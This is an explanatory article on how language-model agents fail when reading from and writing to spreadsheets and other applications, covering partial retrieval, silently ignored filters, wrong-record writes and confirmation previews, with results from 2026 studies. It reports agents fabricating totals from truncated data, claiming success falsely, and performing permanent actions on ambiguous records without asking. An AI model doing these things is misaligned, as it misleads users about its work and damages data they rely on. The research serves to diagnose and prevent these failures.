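# Reliability failures when language-model agents write to spreadsheets and other applications, and what confirmation previews guarantee

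## How a chatbot reads from and writes to another application

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own, the model can describe a change to a spreadsheet, but the user has to make it. The companies that build chatbots have linked their models to other software, so a chatbot can now look up a customer record, move a calendar entry or edit a spreadsheet cell. An agent is a language model that acts on other software by issuing structured requests and reading the results. A write is any request that creates, changes or deletes data in an application.

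Writes can go wrong even without an attacker. An agent may read only half of a table, pick the wrong customer, edit the cell below the correct one, or report a change it never made. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both offer confirmation previews, in which the chatbot shows a proposed write and the user must approve it before it runs.

### What current products can change

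Once a user links a Google account, ChatGPT can create, update, move, share and delete Google Drive files, including Sheets, if the account's permissions and any workplace administrator allow it, according to OpenAI's *Google Drive app and setup in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* covers mailboxes, calendars and contact management for Microsoft accounts. A separate ChatGPT sidebar edits whichever spreadsheet the user has open in Excel or Google Sheets. Anthropic's links to Google Docs, Sheets and Slides let Claude create files and edit them live in a pane beside the chat. Claude also has an Excel add-in.

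Whether the user sees a write before it happens depends on the settings. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four: ask before everything, read freely but ask before changes, approve low-risk actions automatically, and (for some individual apps and accounts) allow all supported actions without further prompts. OpenAI gives editing a file or record as an example of an action that may need additional review. This leaves unclear how ChatGPT classifies a change to a single cell. By default, Anthropic requires explicit approval for each action Claude takes through its Google connectors. In Claude's Auto mode, actions run without approval unless an automated check flags them as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions.

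The companies also expect users to check the result. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets* advises them to review formulas, calculations and changed cells, and to duplicate important files before editing. For Google files, OpenAI's *Creating and editing documents, spreadsheets, and presentations with ChatGPT Work* has the user choose the account or file, approve the action and then review the file in Google Workspace. Anthropic says Claude's Excel add-in warns users before it overwrites existing data. For financial trades, OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* cautions that neither an approval nor a message from ChatGPT establishes that the provider completed the transaction. By the same reasoning, neither establishes that a spreadsheet edit was completed.

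### An example sheet

A small sheet named "Orders" is enough to show most of the ways in which a write can fail.

| Row | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order number | Customer | Amount | Status |
| 2 | 1041 | Ana Ruiz | 120 | open |
| 3 | 1042 | J. Patel | 80 | open |
| 4 | 1043 | Lee Wong | 200 | open |
| 5 | 1044 | J. Patel | 150 | open |
| 6 | 1045 | Mia Cole | 60 | open |
| 7 | | | 610 | |

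Cell C7 contains the formula `=SUM(C2:C6)`, and the spreadsheet displays its result, 610. The user types "mark J. Patel's order as paid" and means order 1044. A correct edit changes D5 from "open" to "paid" and changes nothing else on the sheet.

A spreadsheet address combines a column letter with a row number, so D5 is the cell where column D meets row 5, and A2:D6 is the block that holds all five orders. The address identifies a place on the sheet, not the order stored there. If a colleague inserts a row above Lee Wong, order 1044 moves down to row 6 and D5 now holds Lee Wong's status. The spreadsheet adjusts its own formula for the new row, but nothing adjusts a "D5" that an agent worked out a minute earlier. The order number, 1044, stays with its order wherever the row goes. A value that identifies a record regardless of its position is called a key.

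### Tool calls, connectors and the Model Context Protocol

A language model only produces text, so ordinary code has to carry out the operations it specifies. A developer supplies the model with a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally defines the arguments the tool accepts. To use a tool, the model produces a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and values for its arguments. The code around the model, known as the harness, runs or blocks the call and adds the result to the model's next input.

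A connector is the software that passes a chatbot's call to an application and returns the response. For example, Google builds and runs the connector that Claude uses to search Google Drive. According to Anthropic, Claude works through the individual user's Google login and has no access to files that the user couldn't open themselves. This protects other people's files, but it doesn't stop an agent from writing to the wrong row of a file the user can edit.

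Without a common format, each chatbot would need its own connector for each application. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is such a format. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems, as Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, recounts. A connector built to the protocol is a "server" that offers tools, and the chatbot application runs a "client" that talks to it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification's July 2026 revision, defines what passes between them. If a spreadsheet connector offered a tool named `update_cell`, the client's request for the correct write would look like this, with some required metadata left out:

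```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "update_cell",
    "arguments": { "sheet": "Orders", "cell": "D5", "value": "paid" }
  }
}
```

The request contains a cell address and a value but not the customer's name or the order number, so the application could not tell from the request if D5 belonged to the wrong order. A connector could instead offer a tool that takes order number 1044 and finds the row itself. MCP permits both designs because the server's author decides what arguments its tools take.

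### One request, stage by stage

The request about J. Patel's order passes through seven stages, and each has its own way of failing.

1. The user asks. "J. Patel's order" fits both 1042 and 1044, so the request may not single out one record.
2. The agent reads the sheet through a tool call. Partial retrieval means that only some of the relevant data comes back: an agent that receives rows 2 to 4 finds one J. Patel and has no reason to suspect another.
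3. The agent chooses a record. If it settles on 1042, the result is a wrong-record write.
4. The agent turns the record into an address. An agent that correctly chooses 1044, counts it as the fourth order and forgets the header row arrives at D4, and this wrong-cell write marks Lee Wong's order as paid.
5. The agent issues the call, perhaps after a preview. The user may approve a preview of the wrong write, or the rows may have moved since the agent read them.
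6. The agent receives a response. The connection can drop after the application has made the change and before the response arrives, which leaves the agent unable to tell whether the write happened.
7. The agent reports to the user. In a false success it claims that the task is done when the application's data show that it is not.

Retrying after a lost response is riskier for some writes than for others. Setting cell D5 to "paid" twice does no harm, but adding a new order twice creates a duplicate and inflates the total. OpenAI therefore advises users to check the destination file before retrying an action whose outcome is unclear.

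The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and that the client show the user the call's inputs before contacting the server. A product can ignore these recommendations and still conform to the protocol. A server may also respond to a call by requesting more input instead of completing it. If a connector's tool accepted a customer's name, the connector could use such a request to have the user specify which of J. Patel's two orders they meant. This doesn't help when the connector receives only the cell reference "D5", because the agent has already chosen between the orders, rightly or wrongly, and the connector can't detect that there was any ambiguity.

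An early mistake can also pass through every later stage without causing an error. Suppose J. Patel has more than one order and the agent picks the wrong one, order 1042. It correctly works out that the order's status is in D3, the call is valid, and the application makes the change. The agent then reports that it has marked J. Patel's order as paid, which is true of order 1042 but not of the order the user meant.

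### Errors that the application announces, and silent ones

Connectors reach most applications through an application programming interface (API), the set of requests that the application accepts from other programs. A web API returns a numeric status code with each response. Codes from 200 to 299 indicate success. A 403 means the account lacks permission, a 404 means the requested item does not exist, and a 429 means too many requests arrived in too short a time. Codes of 500 and above indicate a fault on the application's side.

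MCP also has its own error reporting. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a failed API request, an invalid value or a breach of a business rule comes back as an ordinary tool result with the field `isError` set to true. Clients should pass such results to the model so it can correct the call and retry. A call to an unknown tool or a malformed request instead produces a protocol error, which clients may or may not pass on. However, Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, in the documentation for server developers, describes a protocol error as a response that the model never sees. What the model learns about a failure also depends on the connector's code. If the code catches a 403 and returns "could not update" as a normal result, the model can recognize the failure only from the wording.

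If the user can view the Orders sheet but not edit it, the application refuses the write with a 403, the connector sets `isError`, and the agent can explain the problem. If the user can edit the sheet and the agent writes "paid" into D3 instead of D5, the application returns a success code and `isError` is false. Both are accurate, because the application carried out the request it received. An application can reject only requests that break a rule someone has written into it (the specification's example is a flight booking with a departure date in the past), and "paid" is as acceptable in D3 as in D5. MCP also allows a client to check that a result has the expected structure, but a write to the wrong row returns a result with that structure too.

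The write to D3 is a silent failure, meaning that whoever relies on the result gets no sign that anything went wrong. A failure can be silent for the user but not for the agent, as when the agent receives the 403 but tells the user that the order is now paid. Reads can also fail silently. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting apps in ChatGPT* points out that ChatGPT may find a file's name without retrieving its contents. It adds that an app that can read information may still be unable to change it.

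### Grading an agent by the final state of the data

Neither a success code nor the agent's own report shows that a task went right, so three widely used benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) grade agents by checking the data after they finish. Tau-bench and its successor tau2-bench simulate customer service. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), a simulated customer in tau2-bench makes a request to an airline, a retailer or a telecom company, the agent handles it with tool calls, and a program compares the final state of the system with the state that the task specifies. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. AppWorld sets tasks in simulated personal apps for email, calendars, payments, music and shopping, and runs unit tests, small programs that check whether the data changed as it should have.

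Applied to the Orders sheet, this kind of grading would require "paid" in D5 and every other cell unchanged. An agent would score 0 if it wrote to D3, or if it wrote nothing, whether it then claimed success or admitted the failure. Because the score does not separate false claims of success from honest failures, Advani also had to examine what the agents claimed. An agent that never noticed the second J. Patel and chose row 5 by luck would score 1. Cao and colleagues, whose work Advani discusses, use the term "corrupt success" for a related problem, in which an agent skips a required check or invents a communication and still reaches the correct final state.

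Final-state grading requires someone to write down the correct result in advance. Benchmark designers do this for every task, but the owner of a real Orders sheet has no such record, and only the user knows that "J. Patel's order" meant order 1044.

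## Reads that return only part of the data

An agent usually has to read data before changing a record. When the application returns only part of that data (partial retrieval), the response often looks complete, because the application reports success and the rows are genuine. The agent can then reason correctly from what it received and still write something wrong.

### What cuts a read short

Many applications return long lists one page at a time. A request for all orders returns only the first page. The response sometimes includes a total count, a flag such as `has_more`, or a cursor, a marker the caller sends back to get the next page. With a page size of three, a read of the Orders sheet would return rows 2 to 4, and the agent would need a second call to reach order 1044.

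Data can also go missing between the application and the model. A language model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once, and long tool results make its later tool calls less accurate. Harnesses therefore truncate, mask or compress long results, or write them to files that the agent has to open or search, according to *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026). Connectors may also shorten results.

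An application may ignore a filter, meaning a condition that the returned records should meet, and return too much data. A page limit can then cut off records the agent asked for. Suppose the agent asks for orders where `client` is J. Patel, but the connector's name for that filter is `customer`. If the connector drops the unknown condition, all five orders match. A three-row page would hold only orders 1041 to 1043, and J. Patel's second order would be missing.

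Some searches stop at the first match. A search for J. Patel would then return only order 1042, just as it would if J. Patel had placed only one order.

### From a partial read to a wrong write

Suppose the user asks the agent to put the total value of all orders into a monthly report. The read returns rows 2 to 4, with no sign that the sheet continues. The agent adds 120, 80 and 200 and writes 400 into the report, although the true total is 610. The agent added correctly and chose the right cell, and the application stored the value it received, so the mistake came entirely from the read. Nothing in the report shows that the total covers only three rows.

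A partial read would cause the same problem with other requests. If the user had asked the agent to mark every open order as paid, it would have updated three orders and left two unchanged.

The agent could have avoided the wrong total by reading C7, where the spreadsheet adds up all five orders. A calculation inside the application doesn't depend on how many rows reach the agent, but it can still be wrong if the application doesn't apply the conditions the agent intended.

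### What zero results can mean

An empty response has at least three possible explanations. There may be no matching data, as when the agent searches the Orders sheet for orders with the status "paid" and none has that status. The search may use the wrong term, as when the agent searches for "unpaid" but the sheet uses "open". Or the account may lack access to the data. Requesting a specific file without permission should produce an error, but a search that covers only the files the account can open returns no match for a sheet that a colleague has not shared.

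Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, showed how hard it is to tell a query with no matches from one that the application failed to interpret. They sent four calls to a commercial service that finds people by job and employer, changing only how they wrote two of the filters.

| Seniority | Company size | Results |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
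| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | no filter | 160,884 |

All four calls returned status code 200 and no error. The service uses the term `vp` and writes the range from 51 to 200 with a comma. The second call used a reasonable synonym for `vp` and returned no records, which suggests that companies of that size have no vice presidents. The third call wrote the range with a hyphen and returned the same count as the call with no size filter, so the service had discarded the size condition. Fewer than one in five of the 160,884 records counted met that condition. An agent may recheck an empty result, but it has little reason to check a large and plausible one.

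The cause is how services publish their rules. A schema can list every value that a parameter accepts, which lets software reject anything else. Software can't enforce a rule that is only implied by text in the description, such as "for example 'executive'", though the text can guide a reader. In an audit of 2,501 public API descriptions with 721,320 parameters, Li and colleagues found that only 15.2% of the parameters declared any rule that software could check. About 40% of the API descriptions stated at least one rule in prose that their schema left out.

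The team then altered valid calls in ways that a language model plausibly might, and sent them to services from 27 vendors. Excluding variants that a service interpreted correctly, all 111 calls that broke a machine-checkable rule produced an error. Of the 61 that broke a rule stated only in prose, 44 failed silently. Of the 111 errors, 110 came from Monid, the intermediary through which the team reached the services. Monid checked each call against the schema and stopped the bad ones before they reached a vendor, so these errors are better evidence about validation than about the vendors. The team discloses an affiliation with the organisation that runs Monid, and its live tests cover only cheap, read-only services available through Monid.

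They also gave twelve models from eight families, including DeepSeek, Grok, Llama and Mistral models, ordinary requests to answer with these services. One service accepted eighteen department names but mentioned only one, as an example. The models failed to use an accepted name in all 88 attempts. After the researchers listed the accepted names in the schema, none of 89 attempts failed this way. A connector's developer can therefore prevent this kind of empty result without waiting for a better model.

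Of the full conversations, 94 ended on a response with zero rows. In 41% of these, the agent told the user that no such people existed, and in 12% it invented a figure. One answer was "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies." Most answers included some hedge, and denials without one made up 28%. Agents tried another value in only 11 of the 94 cases, and none of them recovered a result. Two agents looking for information security staff tried several synonyms, such as "security" and "cybersecurity", but the accepted term was `it`.

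Li and colleagues advise agent builders to repeat an empty query without its filter. That would help expose an empty table or missing access, but it can't always distinguish a true zero from one caused by the wrong filter word. On the Orders sheet, searches for "paid" and "unpaid" both return 0 with the filter and 5 without it. Reading the status column would show the agent that the sheet uses "open" for unpaid orders.

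Complete documentation would also prevent a subtler error. Another service's documentation described the condition of a car as "used or new", although the service also accepted a value for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified cars, the models requested `used` in all 23 calls and received plausible rows for used cars in general. No check on the response alone could catch this error, because the service did exactly what the call specified.

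### Filters and page sizes that public services ignore

Scientific databases behave similarly. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested 15 public research APIs. They sent each one a query with no filter, the same query with the documented filter, and two or three versions with a plausible but wrong filter name. Ten APIs returned a success code and the unfiltered count for at least one wrong name. In the worst case, the count was 691 times too large. Three APIs silently dropped a filter whose value contained a typo, such as a malformed date.

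The team also asked for more records per page than each API allows. Of the 14 APIs where they could test this, 6 returned fewer records than requested and gave no error. In total, 11 of the 15 APIs had at least one silent fault. The researchers made the mistakes on purpose, so these figures describe how the APIs respond to bad requests but don't measure how often agents send them.

A small error in a connector's documentation can consistently lead models to make such requests. On nine of the APIs, seven open-weight models (published for others to run) answered 92.1% of counting questions correctly with accurate documentation. When the researchers changed one filter name in the documentation, the same models gave a wrong count in 89.8% of runs.

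One way to detect an ignored filter is to change its value and see whether the count changes. All five orders on the example sheet are open, so a search for open orders returns 5 whether or not the filter works. A search for paid orders should return 0, and a second 5 would show that the filter has no effect. This test detected 26 of the 28 ignored filter names in the study. Dip and colleagues built similar tests into SilentGuard, a harness that runs outside the model.

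### Connectors that hide the cut

An application may report that more records exist, but the connector may discard that information. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, used a Gemini model to classify the source code of 418 lookup tools from MCP servers, agent toolkits and five agent benchmarks. Among the MCP and toolkit tools that cap the number of results, 85 (40%) gave no count, flag, cursor or notice to show that more might exist. For 73 of those 85, the underlying API returned such a sign and the connector's code dropped it. For example, the payment company Stripe returns a `has_more` flag with its customer lists, but the audited tool for listing customers omits it.

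A model assigned these labels based on the code, and people did only limited checking. One author compared the labels for 20 tools with the source and agreed with both labels for 18. The sample also doesn't show how often people use each tool.

The size of the cap affects which failures occur. Of the 85 silent tools, 79 return ten records or more, so a search for J. Patel through one of them would list both orders, but a sum over several hundred orders would still be too low. The audit found only seven lookups that return just the first match. Four of these were clear cases, three of them in benchmarks. None of the 82 capped benchmark tools gave any sign of further records, so agents tested on these benchmarks get no practice at responding to such a sign.

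Zhao and colleagues also point out that MCP has no standard field for marking a tool call's result as partial, although it provides a cursor for its own list operations. They cite the June 2025 specification, so the July 2026 revision may differ. Connector developers can still disclose a cut by including a count or a plain sentence in the result, and about 60% of the capped MCP and toolkit tools in the audit gave some such sign.

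*Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) examines ToolUniverse, an environment that links agents to scientific databases and software. Its example of a silent failure is an API that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then presents as "the records". Connectors can lose columns as well as rows.

In the audit, a coding agent compared each database's website, API and connector code for possible gaps, then wrote test questions to check whether each gap affected an answer. Two authors reviewed 198 test cases from 15 databases by hand and confirmed 91 failures, tracing 52 to the API and 25 to the connector. The most common problem was missing data or fields, with 38 occurrences, followed by faults in searching, filtering or ranking, with 20. In one case, the API for a database of molecular structures capped its results, and the capped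 list was reported as complete.

The 91 failures can't be used to estimate how often such tools fail, because the researchers chose tests where the documentation already suggested a problem, but they do help locate the causes. Most arose before the agent had anything to interpret, so a more capable model would have received the same incomplete data. The agent, which ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, generally told the user about explicit errors such as failed authorisation, but often didn't mention that the data might have been truncated.

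### Whether agents ask for the rest

An agent that receives only part of a response has to request the rest. Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, studied logs from a connector that links coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor to project trackers, code hosts and similar services. The connector shortens any response that exceeds a size budget and offers the rest on request. Responses exceeded a budget of 8,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) in 37% of calls that listed a project's large work items and 28% of calls that fetched proposed code changes. No agent in the logs used a pagination cursor to request a second portion; agents went on to their next step instead.

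The rate of exactly zero comes from only one connector. Logs from two outside teams matched some of the study's other findings, but neither set confirmed this one. An agent may also not need the second portion if the first contains what it was looking for.

Another test in the same paper suggests that the needed item's position within the first portion matters little. Five models received a list of file names and had to identify the file that a reported software fault concerned. Better ranking put the right file at the top of the list in about 70% of tasks instead of 50%, but each model's accuracy changed by less than three percentage points. The models could not pick the right file from the list if it was missing, however, and a simple keyword search of the kind coding agents use left it out in 221 of 500 tasks. For the Orders sheet, this suggests that including order 1044 in the results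 matters more than putting it first.

Newer models may also be less likely to stop after one page. In one experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a search returned one matching record and a count of two. Claude Opus 5.5 and two recent GPT models fetched the second record in every run, while most earlier agents did so in fewer than half. Agents could tell from the count that a record was missing, so a connector that drops the count can leave them working with incomplete data.

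### What agents do with truncated data

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how agents react to incomplete data. The researchers built a test environment, RetryRealistic, with real files, databases and a local web server, and wrote 30 tasks that take several tool calls. In each run with a fault, the environment interfered with one chosen call by denying permission, reporting a locked database, or returning a partial result. Partial results had rows cut or, in some web responses, numbers rescaled. Every task had a correct answer that the agent could still reach by another route.

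Four agents completed 2,100 runs with faults, 525 each. A separate model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each final answer with the correct one and graded it as correct, as an honest failure if the agent gave no result or reported the data as unavailable, or as a fabrication if the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value. Fabrication more often means stating something that no tool result supports, but here it also includes an accurate sum of an incomplete set of rows. In one run, the agent received half of the rows and reported their sum, 32,000, as total revenue, when the true figure was 48,750. The total of 400 for the Orders sheet would also count as a fabrication.

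| Fault | Fabricated (%) | Honest failure (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3 | 22.2 | 39.5 |
| Malformed output | 16.4 | 28.1 | 55.6 |
| Permission denied | 15.3 | 78.1 | 6.6 |
| Timeout | 14.7 | 25.3 | 60.0 |
| Network error | 13.9 | 27.8 | 58.3 |
| Sign-in required | 13.2 | 53.4 | 33.3 |
| Program exited with an error | 11.1 | 33.3 | 55.6 |
| Item not found | 11.1 | 30.3 | 58.6 |
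| Database locked | 6.1 | 38.6 | 55.3 |

Agents that received partial data were more likely to succeed than agents that were denied permission, but also far more likely to state something false. Agents that were denied permission almost never answered correctly, but they usually admitted it. The 38.3% figure probably understates the risk, because in 84 of the 307 runs where the partial-data fault took effect, the targeted response contained nothing it could cut or alter.

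To check that the content of the response made the difference, the researchers varied what the same calls returned. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, in 19.8% after a valid but empty one, and in 16.0% after an explicit denial. Fabrication rates after partial data and after denial differed widely for DeepSeek-V4 (25% and 0%) but only slightly for the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B (37% and 33%).

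Kaynar and colleagues call their explanation "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts faulty data when it first receives them and bases its answer on them. The logs don't support the rival explanation that agents retry a failing call repeatedly, lose track, and finally make something up. When a fault persisted and gave a visible error, agents that repeated the call three or more times fabricated an answer in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it at most once. After partial or malformed data, agents repeated the affected call at most once in 554 of 609 runs. Repeating it would not have repaired the data, since the environment returned a degraded result each time. The low number of repeats is therefore evidence that agents didn't question the response, but little evidence of whether a retry would help in a real application.

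Two changes to the agents support the same explanation. When the researchers removed the step in which an agent reasons in writing before it acts, fabrication after partial data rose from 38% to 52%. An instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value reduced fabrication overall, from 17.3% to 13.7%, but not after partial data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. The instruction can't help an agent that hasn't noticed the gap. The paper's monitoring system, which compares answers with tool results, also helped least with truncated data, because a sum over the wrong rows still matches the rows the agent received.

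The kind of fault explained about 6% of the variation in fabrication, and the choice of model explained about 4%. Across all faults, DeepSeek-V4 fabricated an answer in 5.5% of runs, Llama-3.1-70B in 18.7%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0% and Llama-3.1-8B in 25.9%. Even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated an answer in 27.2% of its runs with partial data.

The choice of these four models limits how far the rates apply to current products. The two Llama models date from 2024, Claude Haiku 4.5 is the small model in its family, and the strongest Claude model in the study served only as the judge. The researchers also graded the agents' answers, not what they wrote into an application, so it is an inference that an agent would enter a wrong total into a cell. More recent models are still vulnerable when the response contains no clue to the fault. In a test catalogue that returned only counts, Dip and colleagues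 found that three GPT-5.6 models without safeguards reported a wrong number in 59.0% to 89.4% of runs with a silent fault.

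## Choosing the wrong record

An agent can have complete data and still change the wrong record. After reading the whole Orders sheet, it has to decide which of J. Patel's two orders the user means. It makes a wrong-record write if it marks order 1042 as paid when the user meant 1044.

### The right tool on the wrong record

Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, give this error a formal definition. An "entity" is anything an action can target, such as a person, a document, a calendar event or an order. "Binding" is the step in which the agent matches the user's words to one entity. Let t* be the correct tool for a request and e* the entity the user meant. If an action *a* uses the tool t(a) on the entity ê(a), it is a binding failure when

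t(a) = t* and ê(a) ≠ e*.

For the request about J. Patel, t* is the tool that changes an order's status and e* is order 1044. An agent that uses this tool on order 1042 meets both conditions. An agent that deletes order 1044 makes a different mistake, because it has the right record but the wrong tool. Some requests refer to several entities, as in "send Alex the latest launch document", and one wrong match makes the whole action a failure.

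The definition assumes that the request and the data together identify one entity. Babu and Indukuri treat a reference as truly ambiguous when several candidates remain plausible and only the user can say which is meant. They count any action on such a request as unsafe. "J. Patel's order" is truly ambiguous because both open orders belong to the same customer, so even a correct guess of 1044 would be unsafe. If order 1042 were already paid, only 1044 would be a plausible target and the agent could safely act on it.

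### What a purpose-built test shows

Babu and Indukuri wrote 60 tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tracking. They ran them on five models (two from Amazon's Nova family, two Claude models and Llama 3.3 70B) with six methods, for 1,800 runs. Four methods required the agent to act. One of these gave the model the request and all the tools, two filtered the tools first, and one added a list of candidate records. The other two methods placed a gate before the action, so the agent could decline or ask a question.

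| Method | Wrong record (%) | Completed correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 26.0 | 74.0 |
| Tools filtered by relevance | 24.0 | 75.0 |
| Tools filtered by the next step needed | 25.7 | 74.3 |
| Candidate records supplied | 26.0 | 74.0 |
| Confidence gate | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Gate that also requires recorded evidence | 0.0 | 26.0 |

The agents never used the wrong tool, so checking their choice of tool would have missed all of these errors. Giving them the candidate records did not change the overall error rate. They could see the alternatives, but they were not required to decide whether the request identified only one record.

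The confidence gate requires the best candidate to match the request well enough and to match it clearly better than the second-best candidate does. Orders 1042 and 1044 match "J. Patel's order" equally well, so the agent has to ask. In the experiment, the models made this comparison themselves, as the prompt instructed. Babu and Indukuri did not train or calibrate a separate scoring model.

The 26% rate depends heavily on which tasks the researchers wrote. With direct calls, the agents chose the wrong record in 78 of 300 runs. The rates published for each type of ambiguity imply that 65 of these errors came from 13 tasks. Eight were calendar tasks in which the right event depended on time, and direct calls failed on them in every run. The other five were truly ambiguous, so an agent that had to act could not avoid an error. Direct calls caused no wrong-record errors in tasks with similar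 document versions, similar customer accounts or near-duplicate records.

A different mix of tasks would therefore have produced a very different rate. Babu and Indukuri warn that their figures don't estimate how common the error is in deployed agents, and that other prompts might have made the four action-first methods safer.

### A rule for when an agent may act

Zhao and colleagues ask what an agent must know before it acts, a question the gate settles with a threshold. They start from the linguistic theory of presupposition, which concerns what a sentence takes for granted. "Mark J. Patel's order as paid" takes for granted that exactly one order fits the description. A listener usually accepts such an assumption unless someone objects, and for an agent, a tool result can serve as the objection.

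Their rule permits an action only if every claim behind the request meets at least one of three conditions before the user loses the chance to object:

- The claim is settled, meaning that the agent's tool results show it to be true. A complete list of orders with only one for J. Patel would settle the claim that one order fits.
- The claim is resolved, meaning that the agent has put it to the user as an open question and the user has answered in favour of the action or authorised it anyway. If the user replies "1044", the agent may change that order.
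- The claim is disclosed, meaning that the agent has told the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. The agent could mark 1042 as paid and immediately say that 1044 also fits.

Let σ be the set of sheet states that could have produced the tool results so far, and let φ be the set of states in which the claim is true. The claim is settled if every state in σ is also in φ, refuted if no state in σ is in φ, and open otherwise.

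A search that stops at the first match can't show whether the sheet has one J. Patel order or two, because it returns the same result either way. If the search also returns a total of two matches, that rules out a single order, and the agent can open the second record or ask the user straight away.

### When reading cannot reveal the second record

Under the rule, an agent should ask when it can't tell whether a claim is true, but some tools give it no way to notice that asking matters. Zhao and colleagues prove a limit on what any agent can do with such tools.

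J. Patel has only order 1042 in one version of the Orders sheet, and has both 1042 and 1044 in another. The agent can read the sheet only through a search that returns the first match, so every read produces the same result in both versions. Each of the agent's moves depends only on the request and the results so far, which are the same in both versions. An agent that acts without asking in 95% of runs when Patel has one order must therefore do so in 95% of runs when Patel has two.

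Formally, α₁ is the probability that the agent acts before asking anything when one record matches, and α₂ is that probability when two match. The agent includes the model, its prompt and any added checks. If every permitted read returns results with the same probabilities in both cases, then α₁ = α₂. If those probabilities differ slightly, then |α₁ − α₂| ≤ ε, where ε is the largest difference between the two cases in the probability of any set of transcripts. A transcript records what the agent did and read before it acted or asked. If ε is 0.05, α₁ and α₂ can differ by at most five percentage points.

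A second result covers safeguards such as a warning in the prompt or a program that reviews the transcript before the call. If the agent's reads can't show whether one record matches or two, a safeguard makes the agent less likely to act without asking by the same amount in both cases. It can prevent wrong-record writes only by causing equally many needless questions when there is just one record. To do better, the agent needs a new read, such as a search that lists every match. The limit doesn't apply to an agent that can read the whole customer column of the Orders sheet, because that column shows J. Patel twice.

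### Hiding, counting and listing a second match

Zhao and colleagues measured how often agents act in these situations. They wrote 16 requests of the form "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva". The agent had a search tool, a tool that opened a record by its identifier, and an action tool whose description said the action was permanent. The system prompt stated only the agent's role. There was no user to answer questions, so any action taken when two records matched broke the rule.

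The tests covered 36 earlier agents and, separately, three of the newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra). Each agent ran 80 times per condition. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent acted.

| Matching records | What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | The record | 80 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
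| Two | First match only | 79 | 100 | 93 | 96 |
| Two | First match, with the limit stated in the tool's description | 84 | 38 | 81 | 68 |
| Two | First match, with a note that others may match | 79 | 3 | 14 | 9 |
| Two | One match and a count of two | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | Both matches | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the earlier agents, seeing a count of the matching records was much weaker protection than seeing the full list. Most of them could report the count correctly when asked. Several models mentioned the count in nearly all the runs where they still cancelled a reservation.

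Earlier agents that saw only a count acted in 8% of runs when they opened the second record and 74% when they did not. Because the agents chose whether to open it, the difference could partly reflect cautious agents being more likely both to open the record and to refrain from acting. However, the gap was still 48 percentage points between runs of the same agent on the same request. For the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of runs in which it opened the second record from 8% to 95%. The share of two-match runs in which it acted fell from 95% to 3%, while the share with one match stayed close to 100%.

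The newest models never acted when the search results listed the second record or included it in a count. They acted almost every time when the results omitted it, as the bound implies for any agent that acts readily on a single match. Agents that trusted the plain first-match tool had a reason to proceed, because its description resembled that of the tool that listed every match.

The wording of the request also affected whether agents acted. Zhao and colleagues added "There is only one" to requests for which the search counted two matches. The 18 earlier agents that reliably acted on clear requests then acted 78% of the time, up from 65%. GLM-4.7's rate rose from 9% to 95%, and it mostly stopped opening the second record.

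A false claim about the selected record itself had the opposite effect. A user asked an agent to delete a folder or change a similar record, and the tool's count showed that the record still had one item attached. The 27 earlier agents acted in 67% of runs when the user made no claim, but in 28% when the user added that the record was empty. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these agents check a claim against the record they are about to change, but accept claims about other records without checking. This explanation is tentative because the two sets of requests also differed in other ways. If it holds, a user who adds "it's J. Patel's only order" could make some earlier agents more likely to change the wrong order.

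A full list also gave less protection when the user combined two requests. When the user named a unique record and then one with two matches, 29 of the 36 earlier agents acted on the ambiguous request in at least a third of runs. When agents acted on it, they changed both matching records 87% of the time. On the Orders sheet, an agent told to "mark Mia Cole's order as paid, and J. Patel's too" might therefore mark all three orders.

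### Two customers with the same name

The single-request tests leave out the conversation in which an agent could clear up the confusion, so Zhao and colleagues modified the retail tasks in tau-bench, the simulated customer-service benchmark. One of its lookup tools takes a name and a zip code and returns the first customer who matches. No two of the 500 customers in the original data share both details, so the original benchmark can't test what happens when the tool omits a second match.

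The researchers added a second customer to 87 tasks, with the same name and zip code as the requester but a different street address, email and order history. Thirteen earlier agents each handled every task, with DeepSeek V3.2 simulating the user, for a total of 1,131 conversations per condition.

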